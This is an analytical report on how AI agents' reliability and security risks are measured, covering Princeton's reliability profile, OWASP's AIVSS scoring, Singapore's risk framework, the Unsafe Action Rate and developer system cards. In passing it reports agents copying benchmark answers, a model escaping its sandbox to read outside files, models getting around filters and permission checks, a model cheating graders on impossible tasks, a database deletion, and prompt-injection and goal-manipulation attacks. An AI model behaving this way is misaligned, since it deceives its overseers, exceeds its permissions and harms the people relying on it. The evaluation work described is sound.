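Rabanser and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, four from Google and five from Anthropic, all released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, open files and combine several pieces of information. People typically answer more than 90% of these questions correctly. The second was the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that passed the audit by Cuadron and colleagues.

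Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which minimizes randomness in how a model picks its next word. Most of the remaining variation then came from causes such as rounding and server load. Developers often use higher temperatures because they can improve accuracy, so the study may overstate how consistent agents would be at those settings.

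The public figures for τ-bench seem to come from three runs per task, though. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three per task). No whole number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) gives that percentage, and the model's outcome consistency also fits three runs but not five.

The final version also fixed the GAIA tests. The earlier scaffold left the correct answers in a folder that agents could open, and many agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. A missing software component also made every task with an Excel file fail. Figures from the preprint, which covered 14 models, therefore can't be reliably compared with the current ones.

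The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. As of November 25, 2026, the tracker had no further models, so its results cover only agents at least six months old.

### Results

GPT-5.5 and its predecessor GPT-5.2 show how differently the metrics can move. The figures below are from Princeton's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

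| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Trajectory distribution | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Trajectory sequence | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Resource consistency | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Fault robustness | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Brier score | 0.70 | 0.84 |
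| Compliance | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Harm severity | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Overall reliability (without safety) | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 and predictability improved a lot, but outcome consistency hardly changed. Assuming three runs per task, the runs agreed on 20 of the 26 tasks for GPT-5.2 and on 21 for GPT-5.5. The small fall in compliance is equally uninformative, because five runs had a violation instead of four.

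The improvement did not extend to GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall reliability of 0.79 there and a consistency of only 0.61. The tracker describes the model as no more reliable on this benchmark than its predecessor. An operator who measured this model on customer service would learn little about how consistently it does open-ended research.

Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows outcome consistency between 0.58 and 0.84 across the 15 models. Claude 3 Haiku shared the top score of 0.84 although it answered only 12.9% of questions correctly. It was consistent mainly because it nearly always failed, so outcome consistency means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

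Every model was more consistent in its mix of actions than in the order it took them. On GAIA, the averages were 0.83 for the mix and 0.67 for the order. Rabanser and colleagues see this as a weakness in planning. They may be right, but order is also the stricter test, because two runs with the same sequence must have the same mix, but not vice versa.

Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a problem in more ways. For most models, resource use was also less predictable on harder GAIA questions. Gemini and Claude models in particular took many more actions on these questions.

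**Robustness.** Fourteen of the 15 models scored at least 0.95 for fault robustness on GAIA, and all of them scored at least 0.91 when the formats changed. The fault scores are weaker evidence than they look, because so few faults probably reached the agents. Rewording the questions made much more difference, with scores from 0.66 to 1.00. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google gives Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.69, meaning its accuracy fell from about 47% to 32% when the questions were worded more casually. A rephrased GAIA question can lead an agent to a completely different web search, whereas a τ-bench customer's request leads to a small set of possible actions however it is worded.

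**Predictability.** Newer models are better calibrated, but often no better at identifying their own failures. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. On the τ-bench tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52 on discrimination, which is almost chance, so a company could not use its stated confidence to decide which customers' cases a person should check.

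GPT-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.70 on τ-bench, worse than the 0.76 it would have had if it had stated its average success rate every time. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, only just above the 0.837 it would have had with a constant answer.

**Safety.** Violations have become much rarer. On the τ-bench tasks, Claude 3 Haiku had a compliance score of 0.36, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.5 and 0.97 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation. On GAIA, where the agents mostly look things up, every model scored at least 0.98.

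Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low or moderate in severity, but the τ-bench scores imply that both OpenAI models had at least one violation in the most severe class. GPT-5.5 had about five runs with violations, and its harm score of 0.40 means that their average weight was 0.6, while a medium violation weighs only 0.5. The same reasoning applies to GPT-5.2. The two models' overall safety scores were still 0.96 and 0.97.

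### Does greater capability bring reliability?

The study mainly found that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. One objection is that this gap will close by itself. A model that completed every task would be perfectly consistent, and its full confidence would always be justified, so separate reliability measures would become redundant.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but reply that current models are far from perfect. They also expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until then, two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The GAIA results support this. GPT-5.5 had 62.8% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.60, while another model had 68.5% accuracy and a consistency of 0.84. The 0.24 gap in consistency is hard to explain by accuracy alone.

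The broader claim of a lag is less secure, because the metrics are less independent of accuracy than the paper suggests. If an agent has the same chance of success on every task, its outcome consistency is 0.64 at 10% accuracy, zero at 50%, and 0.64 again at 90%. As successive models improve from nearly always failing, their consistency will therefore tend to fall before it rises, and this alone could flatten the trend. The Brier score has a different bias, since it tends to rise with accuracy when accuracy is above 50%.

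Reliability also started higher than accuracy, so it had much less room to rise. Averaged over both sets of tasks, Claude 3 Haiku had an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had an accuracy of 80.0% and a reliability of 0.85. A fairer comparison is how far each model falls short of a perfect score. Between these two models, the failure rate fell by about three quarters and the shortfall in reliability by about half. Reliability still improved more slowly on this measure, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

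In the essay on the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues write that agents would be fully reliable in three years if the trend at that time continued in a straight line. They don't expect that, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before the other measures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to get there.

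That threshold is a judgement that depends on what the agent does. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would fail once a day at 99.9% and once every 100 days at 99.999%. One mistaken hotel booking a day might be acceptable, but one deleted database every 100 days would not be. More capable models will probably have higher consistency and Brier scores eventually, since the formulas almost guarantee high scores near perfect accuracy. The remaining failures could still be severe, so severity is the most important part of the profile for an operator to keep measuring as accuracy improves.

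### Other objections

**Consistency is not always desirable.** An assistant that suggests product names should not produce the same list every time, and an agent that always follows the same path may cope badly when something blocks it. Rabanser and colleagues reply that an operator can change the weights or leave a metric out. That is sensible, but it also lets a developer drop any metric that makes the agent look bad. Fixing the weights before running the tests would guard against this. The researchers did something similar when they settled their list of metrics before the experiments.

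The paper gives little guidance on how to set the weights. A review of the preprint on PREreview, a website for public reviews of research, suggests a table that would match weights to the setting, based on factors such as whether actions are reversible and whether a person oversees them. The review also raises the possibility that some of the metrics overlap, which would make the average count the same quality twice. The final paper does not include a correlation analysis to check this.

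**The profiles use only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each.** Rabanser and colleagues concede that these benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that a different scaffold could produce a different profile. They plan to test widely used scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The published profiles can help a developer choose which models to try, but they are not a baseline for a finished product with its own scaffold.

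**A model judge grades safety.** The judge, GPT-4o, is much older than most of the agents it assessed and did poorly on the original airline tasks itself. It may still be a good judge, because spotting a violation is often easier than doing the task correctly. But the study doesn't report how often its verdicts matched human verdicts. If it misses one kind of violation, every agent's compliance score will be too high, and the agents that commit that kind most often will gain the most.

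Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this weakness too, and they list human-validated safety measures as future work. In the meantime, a developer can have people grade a sample of trajectories and correct the scores for the judge's errors. The severity scores need this check most, because a recent model's harm score may depend on only four or five runs. Changing one verdict from medium to high would lower GPT-5.5's harm score from 0.40 to 0.30.

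### Using the profile for release decisions

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to live work, but don't propose any numbers. The right minimum depends partly on whether someone reviews the agent's output before it takes effect. An inconsistent coding assistant is mostly a nuisance if a programmer reviews every suggestion. An agent that answers customers or changes a database without review needs higher minimum scores for the same kind of task.

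They also recommend repeating the tests regularly, and after any change to the model, the prompt or the scaffold, with an alert when a score moves by more than chance would explain. With 26 tasks, only large changes would trigger an alert. To detect a rise in violations from 5% to 8%, for example, a company would need many more runs than the Princeton study used, preferably on tasks from its own business.

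## The OWASP severity score for agent vulnerabilities

The Princeton profile requires a working agent and many test runs. Security teams often have to judge an agent earlier, when they know only its design: which tools it will have, what it will remember, and who will approve its actions. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for this purpose. AIVSS takes the standard severity rating for a software flaw and adjusts it for the agent that contains the flaw.

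### How CVSS rates a software flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard rating and runs from 0 to 10. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw. These cover whether an attacker can reach it over a network, and whether the attack requires special knowledge, an account, or an action by a user. They also cover how badly the attack would affect the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data in the flawed system and in others connected to it. Scores below 4.0 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

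For the current version, 4.0, experts sorted the possible combinations of answers into groups of similar severity and gave each group a score, as OWASP explains. The calculator looks up the group's score, then subtracts a little if the flaw is milder than the worst one in its group.

One of OWASP's examples is an agent that still holds an administrator's credentials from an earlier session. Anyone with an ordinary account can get the agent to use them. The attack is simple, works over a network and gives full control of the system, but doesn't spread to other systems. The vulnerability has a CVSS score of 8.7.

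None of the questions is about how much the software does on its own. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but much worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, AIVSS project chair Ken Huang also argues that CVSS cannot capture how unpredictable agents are.

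### Ten factors for the agent

AIVSS therefore adds ten factors that describe the agent. The assessor scores each factor 0, 0.5 or 1 and sums the scores. The table shows the factors in version 0.8, with scores for a hypothetical agent that handles IT requests from a company's staff.

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if | IT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts on live or critical systems without approval | 1 |
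| Tools | It has no tools, or only read-only ones | It has broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | It accepts only structured inputs | Plain-language requests directly drive its actions | 1 |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Many signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | The same input always leads to the same action | Its actions vary widely and safeguards are weak | 0.5 |
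| Opacity | Logs explain every action | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It remembers across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | It uses one fixed account | It can take on other roles as it runs | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It belongs to a complex group of agents | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | It cannot change itself | It can change its tools or run code it has written | 0 |
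| Total | | | 6.0 |

Most of these answers can come from design documents. Non-determinism is an exception because it describes how the agent behaves. The Princeton group measured it with repeated runs, but an AIVSS assessor estimates it from how tightly the design limits the agent's choices. The tools factor leaves out whether the agent's actions can be undone, which the Agent Reliability Profile for banks uses to rank actions.

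### Version 0.5: an average that lowers the score

The first public formula, in version 0.5 from 2025, averaged the two ratings:

AIVSS = ((CVSS + agent score) / 2) × threat multiplier.

The agent score is the sum of the ten factors. Version 0.5 had a factor for goal-driven planning instead of the one for language. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw and 0.97, the default, if a working method of attack exists.

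Suppose the IT agent has a flaw with a CVSS score of 7. The average of 7 and 6 is 6.5, and the default multiplier reduces it to 6.3. The flaw's rating drops from High to Medium because it is in an agent, which is the opposite of what OWASP intended.

This happens whenever the agent score is lower than the CVSS score. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 would keep that score only in an agent with the maximum on all ten factors. In OWASP's example of such a flaw, an attacker tricks an agent into spreading malicious code through a company's systems. The flaw's AIVSS score is 8.7, which moves it from Critical to High.

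The example also contains an arithmetic error. Its ten factor scores add up to 7.0, but the document gives 8.5. With the correct total, the final score would be 8.0. The totals in the next three examples are half a point too high.

The average ranks agents sensibly against each other, because the same flaw scores higher in a more autonomous agent. But if a company put agents and ordinary software on one list of repairs, the flaws in its agents would rank too low.

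### Version 0.8: amplification

OWASP replaced the average in version 0.8. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the release to March 19, 2026, and no later version appears to have followed. The new formula starts from the CVSS score and closes part of the gap between it and 10:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor.

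For the same flaw in the IT agent, the gap is 3 and the uplift is 3 × 0.6 × 0.97, or about 1.75. With no mitigation, the score is 8.7, so agency now raises the severity.

The mitigation factor is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong. Partial mitigation would reduce the IT agent's score to 7.3, and strong mitigation would reduce it to 5.9. The assessor's judgement of this one factor can outweigh all ten others. With strong mitigation, even a flaw with the maximum score of 10 falls to 6.7, so none can rank above Medium. With partial mitigation, the maximum is 8.3, so none can be Critical.

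OWASP describes agency as a "force multiplier", but the formula adds the uplift to the CVSS score instead of multiplying. Under version 0.8, a harmless flaw with a CVSS score of 0 would therefore score 5.8 in the IT agent, whereas multiplying would leave it at 0.

The uplift is also largest for minor flaws and almost disappears for severe ones. OWASP's ten worked examples, which assume no mitigation, show this.

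| Risk | CVSS | Factor total | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration of several agents | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Access control | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
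| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

By CVSS score, three of these flaws are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. By AIVSS score, seven are Critical and three High. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so AIVSS is less useful than CVSS for deciding which of the ten to fix first. The uplift reverses the order of only one pair here, cascading failures and identity impersonation, although OWASP warns that it can significantly reshuffle the ranking.

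In the last row, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant towards a different goal, so that it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw is minor by CVSS standards, and most of the AIVSS score comes from the agent's design. OWASP's useful advice in such cases is to restrict the agent, for example by shortening its memory or adding human oversight, rather than concentrate on the flaw itself.

### Arithmetic on ordinal ratings

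As OWASP acknowledges, AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws without measuring the distance between them. The step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10, so OWASP warns users not to average scores across flaws.

The same objection applies to the formula, which counts "partial" as 0.5 although nothing shows that it lies exactly halfway between "none" and "full". The IT agent has six partial ratings, and its AIVSS score would be 8.4 (High) if "partial" counted as 0.3 and 9.1 (Critical) if it counted as 0.7. The order of the three levels is the same in every case, so the severity band depends on an arbitrary choice of number. CVSS 4.0 is less exposed to this problem because experts judged whole combinations of answers.

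Adding the factors also gives them equal weight. If a person had to approve each of the IT agent's actions, its score would fall from 8.7 to 8.5. Removing its memory would lower the score by the same amount, though most companies would consider human approval a much stronger protection.

One defence of AIVSS is that a rough score applied consistently is better than each team's private judgement. This argument is reasonable if assessors apply AIVSS consistently and the scores have some relation to real harm.

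### Do assessors agree, and do the scores predict harm?

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) includes the most direct test of agreement. The study identified 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for agents that shop and pay on a user's behalf, and scored them with AIVSS. It then tested whether eight independent experts would reproduce the resulting severity bands.

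Agreement on bands is a lenient test because the bands are wide. Only eight of the 48 threats reached the High band in any version of the system, so raters could often have agreed on a lower band by chance.

Assessors can differ on individual ratings. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating for 60% of the controls and came within one level for 96.7%. They disagreed most when documents described a safeguard but nothing showed that the software enforced it. The AIVSS mitigation factor requires the same kind of judgement.

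If two AIVSS assessors differed by one level on four of the ten factors, always in the same direction, their totals would differ by 2. The flaw in the IT agent would then score 8.7 for one assessor and 9.3 for the other. (Differences in opposite directions would partly cancel out.)

Even OWASP applies its factor definitions loosely in its examples. In one, an agent receives the full score for self-modification because it retrieves false documents from a poisoned reference database. By OWASP's definition, the full score is for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code.

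CVSS has similar problems after many years of use. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) cites earlier research in which different evaluators were likely to give different scores, although CVSS scores are not supposed to depend on who assigns them. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other systems for ranking software flaws and found almost no agreement beyond chance. Some disagreement is expected because the systems have different purposes. One estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw, and another, SSVC, recommends how urgently to act. OWASP is now drafting an SSVC method for assessing agents, intended for use alongside AIVSS, so companies may have to decide what to do when the two disagree.

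No published study appears to have tested whether agents with higher AIVSS scores have more or worse incidents. OWASP calls the 0.67 value for strong mitigation provisional and plans to adjust it once organisations report data. The main check on the scores so far is a December 2025 survey of the project's own contributors. They ranked goal manipulation among the three most severe risks, but it has the lowest score of the ten examples. Cascading failures ranked near the bottom of the survey, despite a score of 9.4, which is rated Critical.

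The mismatch may arise because the contributors judged whole categories of risk, while each score describes one scenario. A manipulated goal does little harm in an assistant that only answers questions, but could do a lot in one that controls a power grid. OWASP treats the survey as support for its approach, but that support seems weaker than OWASP suggests.

### Singapore's capability framework

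*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) introduced the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which comes largely from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The framework starts with a list of risks that apply to every agent and adds more according to what the agent can do, rather than using a single score.

GovTech's *Baseline Risks* page lists 21 risks of the first kind. Fourteen come from an agent's model, tools, instructions and memory. The other seven come from how the system is put together, such as overly broad access rights or a lack of monitoring. In the terms used earlier, this list is a minimum risk set, not a baseline of measurements.

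The additional risks depend on capabilities such as searching the internet, running code or making payments. An agent that can manage files, for example, might delete a database. The organisation rates the impact and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5 and sets a threshold for each. Risks that reach both thresholds require specific safeguards.

Khoo and colleagues assess two hypothetical agents. The first, which searches the web and writes research reports, has 38 applicable risks. Ten remain after applying thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and these lead to 17 safeguards. The second, which builds web apps for people who can't program, has 48 applicable risks. Of these, 25 remain, partly because the company sets a lower likelihood threshold of 3.

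For the second agent, Khoo and colleagues give database deletion an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4, citing the Replit incident. The impact is only moderate because this agent works on a test copy of the app and never touches live data. The rating depends on the agent's environment, which AIVSS mostly covers through the CVSS score.

The framework also covers an agent's own mistakes. AIVSS builds on CVSS, which describes what an attacker could do with a flaw. Nobody attacked Replit's agent, so AIVSS has no obvious starting point for that incident. The framework also produces a list of safeguards, which is more useful to a developer than a score of 8.7.

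Its weakness is that a risk must reach both thresholds. A catastrophic failure with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 would be left off the list for both agents. An organisation could avoid this by keeping every risk with the highest impact rating, however unlikely it seems. The ratings are also judgements, and Khoo and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the listed risks and safeguards are the right ones.

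### The Unsafe Action Rate

The alternative to judging the design is to count what the agent does. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, proposes the Unsafe Action Rate (UAR). Testers put the agent through a set of scenarios, some ordinary and some containing attacks, and search the logs for violations:

UAR = scenarios with at least one violation / all scenarios.

A companion measure, the Policy Adherence Rate, is the share of all actions that follow the rules. Suppose an agent takes 4,000 actions in 200 scenarios and breaks a rule 12 times, across ten scenarios. Its UAR is 10 / 200, or 5%, while its Policy Adherence Rate is 3,988 / 4,000, or 99.7%. The adherence rate looks better mainly because the agent takes many harmless actions, so an agent could raise it just by looking things up more often.

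The UAR depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. An agent that breaks rules in 1% of ordinary scenarios and 30% of attacks has a UAR of 15.5% if half the scenarios are attacks, and 3.9% if a tenth are. Dehghantanha recommends fixing the number of trials for each type of attack and reporting each type separately.

An attacker who fails can try again. The pass@k formula gives an attack that works 5% of the time a 40% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Dehghantanha prefers this worst-case figure for attacks. A baseline should specify whether its UAR is per attempt or over repeated attempts, since the same agent could have a UAR of 5% or 40%.

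After release, developers would repeat the tests whenever they change the agent. Dehghantanha suggests blocking a new version if the UAR for any type of attack rises by more than two percentage points, and gives 100 trials per type as an example of a test budget. That is too few trials for a two-point threshold. If the true rate is 5%, an unchanged agent would fail the check for a given type about a fifth of the time. With eight types of attack, about 85% of retests would produce at least one false alarm. Around 600 trials per type would lower the false alarm rate to about 5% for each type.

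Like the Princeton compliance score, the UAR doesn't measure severity. It also needs a reliable way to detect violations, and the agent should never grade itself. Dehghantanha advises testers to rely on hard evidence where possible, such as changed files and records of network traffic, and to have people check 10–20% of the automatic verdicts.

### What design and behaviour can each show

An agent's design can rule out some kinds of harm before any test. If the software enforces read-only access, an agent cannot delete a database, even if it misreads an instruction or follows an attacker's. Clean test runs can't give the same assurance, because an attacker could still exploit a permission that the agent never misused in testing. In the Replit case, a design review could have found that development work and live customer data shared one database.

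Dehghantanha also proposes a design-based measure, the Privilege-Escalation Distance, which is easier to interpret than a total of ten factors. It is the smallest number of steps between untrusted input and a powerful action. If text from a web page enters the model's input and the model can run commands on a computer, the distance is two. Adding a check between the model and the computer raises it to three. But each step normally counts the same, so a weak filter adds as much distance as human approval.

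An agent's design cannot show how often the agent will break the rules that its permissions allow it to break. In the Princeton tests on airline tasks, models with the same scaffold had very different compliance scores, but their AIVSS factor scores would have been nearly identical.

For the same reason, a design-based score is poor at detecting drift. OWASP recommends a new assessment when the agent gets a new model, tool or memory, when new kinds of attack appear, and at regular intervals. But if a provider updates a model and the agent starts skipping confirmations, all ten factors may stay the same. A repeated UAR test could detect the change.

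The two kinds of measurement work best in sequence. When Aviv and colleagues began their study, no complete public version of the payment system existed to test. They used AIVSS scores to choose the eight most serious threats, then built a test system and showed that attacks based on all eight could work. This was a sensible use of limited effort, but they would have needed to test the low-scoring threats too to check whether they had chosen the right ones.

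OWASP suggests that a committee classify each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk before release, using the AIVSS score and its own judgement. The class determines how much testing the agent needs. OWASP doesn't set a score at which a company should refuse to release an agent.

The AIVSS score partly depends on such tests. To use the mitigation factor of 0.67, an assessor must show that the safeguards work under real operating conditions, and a design document is not enough evidence. A team that has not tested its safeguards should leave the factor at 1.

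## A developer's system card as a pre-release baseline

Companies that build agents usually buy the model from a developer, which has already tested it. A system card is the developer's published report on those tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long and has large sections on how the model behaves as an agent.

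Fable and Mythos are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, whose filters block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser filters. An upgraded pair followed on November 9, announced in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Judging by Mowshowitz's section-by-section review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the upgraded pair's card has a similar layout but adds separate sections on impossible tasks and on escapes from test environments.

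### The Remote Labor Index

Recent releases include capability results on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. The index measures how often agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists much higher scores.

| Model | Remote Labor Index |
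|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

The page gives neither the number of projects nor a margin of error. With 200 projects, for example, a score of 21% would have a standard error of about three percentage points. The difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could then be due to chance, but Fable 5.2's lead would be far too large for that. The table may also understate this lead, because Fable 5.2 ran at its "high" effort setting while the other models ran at their highest available setting.

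The index compares agents with human professionals, which makes the score easy to interpret. A score of 41.3% will mean the same thing next year as long as the projects and the grading stay the same. Like any success rate, though, the index doesn't measure how bad an agent's failures are.

### The agent measures

Many of the agent measures come from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which puts the model through simulated scenarios and scores its conduct. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the audit of Opus 5.5 used roughly 2,000 scenarios. Anthropic also runs separate attack tests and monitors its staff's use of the model. The results below are for Mythos 5.1 and come from the card's executive summary.

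| Measure | Evidence | Comparator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting instructions planted in content | External benchmark | Earlier Claude models | Most robust to date |
| Refusing malicious coding and computer tasks | Agent tests | Recent Claude models | Comparable |
| Ignoring explicit constraints | Behavioural audit | Previous models | Less likely |
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | Behavioural audit | Previous models | Less likely |
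| Accepting claims of authorisation that it cannot verify | Behavioural audit | Opus 5 | Somewhat more likely |
| Working around filters or permission checks | Monitoring of internal use | None | Under 0.01% of monitored completions |

Only the last row has a number. For the others, the summary gives no count of attempts, rate or margin of error, so an operator has to look in the detailed results. The results on planted instructions, usually called prompt injection, are split into coding, computer use and web browsing, and an operator should use the part that matches its own agent.

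The 0.01% is a share of completions, so an operator needs to convert it to a share of runs before using it. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent typically produces one at every step. If 0.01% of completions involved a workaround, and the cases were spread evenly, just under 2% of 200-step runs would contain one. The true figure could be lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and the cases may cluster in a few runs. It could also be higher, because monitoring can miss cases.

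Anthropic adds that the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases, not pursuing a goal of its own. That matters for judging whether the model is scheming against its users, but it matters much less to a customer who has lost a database.

The card also reports that, during external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox (an isolated test environment) to read files outside it. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity. The same behaviour on a hospital's server could expose patient records, so an operator can't simply copy the developer's rating.

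**Destructive actions.** The opening summary of Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as "much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions" or to exceed the limits it has been given. The summary gives an exact count for a capability test, in which Opus 5.5 cut a web app's loading times in 39 of 40 attempts. A similar count for destructive actions would be more useful to an operator than the comparison with recent models. "Much less likely" could describe a fall from 10% to 2% or from 0.1% to 0.02%, but few companies would let an agent with a 2% rate of destructive actions work unsupervised.

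An agent can pass a coding test by exploiting the grader instead of doing the work, for example by writing a program that returns the answers the test expects. Testers can measure this with tasks that have no honest solution, so any pass must come from cheating. According to *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, allthings.how's summary of an April 2026 card, Opus 4.7 cheated on 45% of such tasks, and on 12.5% when its instructions forbade cheating.

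The instruction reduced cheating by almost three quarters, but the agent still cheated on one task in eight. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where most tasks have an honest solution. They are useful to an operator, though, because they suggest that a line in the agent's instructions can change its behaviour more than a new version of the model might.

### Comparing Anthropic's models with OpenAI's

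Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 compares GPT-6 Astra with Claude on many capability benchmarks, but has no rows for planted instructions, destructive actions, false reports of finished work or cheating. A buyer can therefore see that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are about equally good at freelance projects, but not which of them breaks more rules while doing them.

Even the capability comparisons need care. In one cybersecurity test in the table, each developer's score comes from a different set of tasks. Anthropic says in the 5.1 card that it generally takes other developers' figures from their own publications or public leaderboards, so the scaffold around each model may differ. Two ways of scoring the same work can also rank models differently. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 scores higher than Opus 5.5 when graders use a checklist (66.1% to 61.2%) but lower on Elo (1785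 to 1800), a rating normally based on head-to-head comparisons.

OpenAI has also tended to publish less. After reading two of Anthropic's cards, Mowshowitz called the card for an earlier OpenAI model stingy in the review *GPT 5.5*. A buyer can't compare measures that only one developer reports, though a longer card is not necessarily a better baseline. Outside benchmarks could help if both developers ran the same version of each and stated which safeguards were on.

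### When the comparator is the previous model

Most of the results for Mythos 5.1 in the table above are comparisons with earlier Claude models, and the card's summary gives no maximum rate for any of them. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports all three comparisons, but a developer that reported only one could make the same result look like progress or decline, depending on which earlier model it chose.

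Comparing each model only with the last one also lets the acceptable level of risk rise over time. Suppose a model takes a destructive action in 2% of test scenarios, and each new version does so 20% more often than the last. The rate rises to 2.4%, 2.9%, 3.5%, 4.1% and then 5.0%. With 1,000 scenarios, the first increase is smaller than the sampling error, so a developer could honestly call the new version comparable with the old one. After five such releases, the rate is two and a half times the original. A 3% limit set at the start would have blocked the third upgrade.

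Anthropic's 2026 releases show how a less robust model can become the baseline for a later one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published in May, reports that the model was less robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.7. Anthropic released it anyway, with safeguards that it said closed the gap. In June, Anthropic said Mythos 5 was broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and another recent model in its vulnerability to attacks. Readers couldn't tell from the comparison with Opus 4.8 alone whether the standard had fallen. It probably hadn't, because Mythos 5 also had the best result so far on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company.

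There is still a good argument for using earlier models as a baseline. A developer doesn't know what its customers will do with the model, so it can't set a single tolerable rate of ignored constraints for both a writing assistant and a payments agent. But customers have used an earlier model for months and know roughly how much harm its failures cause them, so a result such as "half as many violations as the model you use now" is useful to them.

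A developer could keep this advantage and still prevent the drift by including the same older model in every card. If the tests change, as τ-bench's did, it would have to rerun that model on the new version. An operator can do the same with its own tests, and can also set absolute limits because it knows what the agent will do.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

For the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons, Anthropic sets thresholds before testing, but these are harder to apply than they sound.

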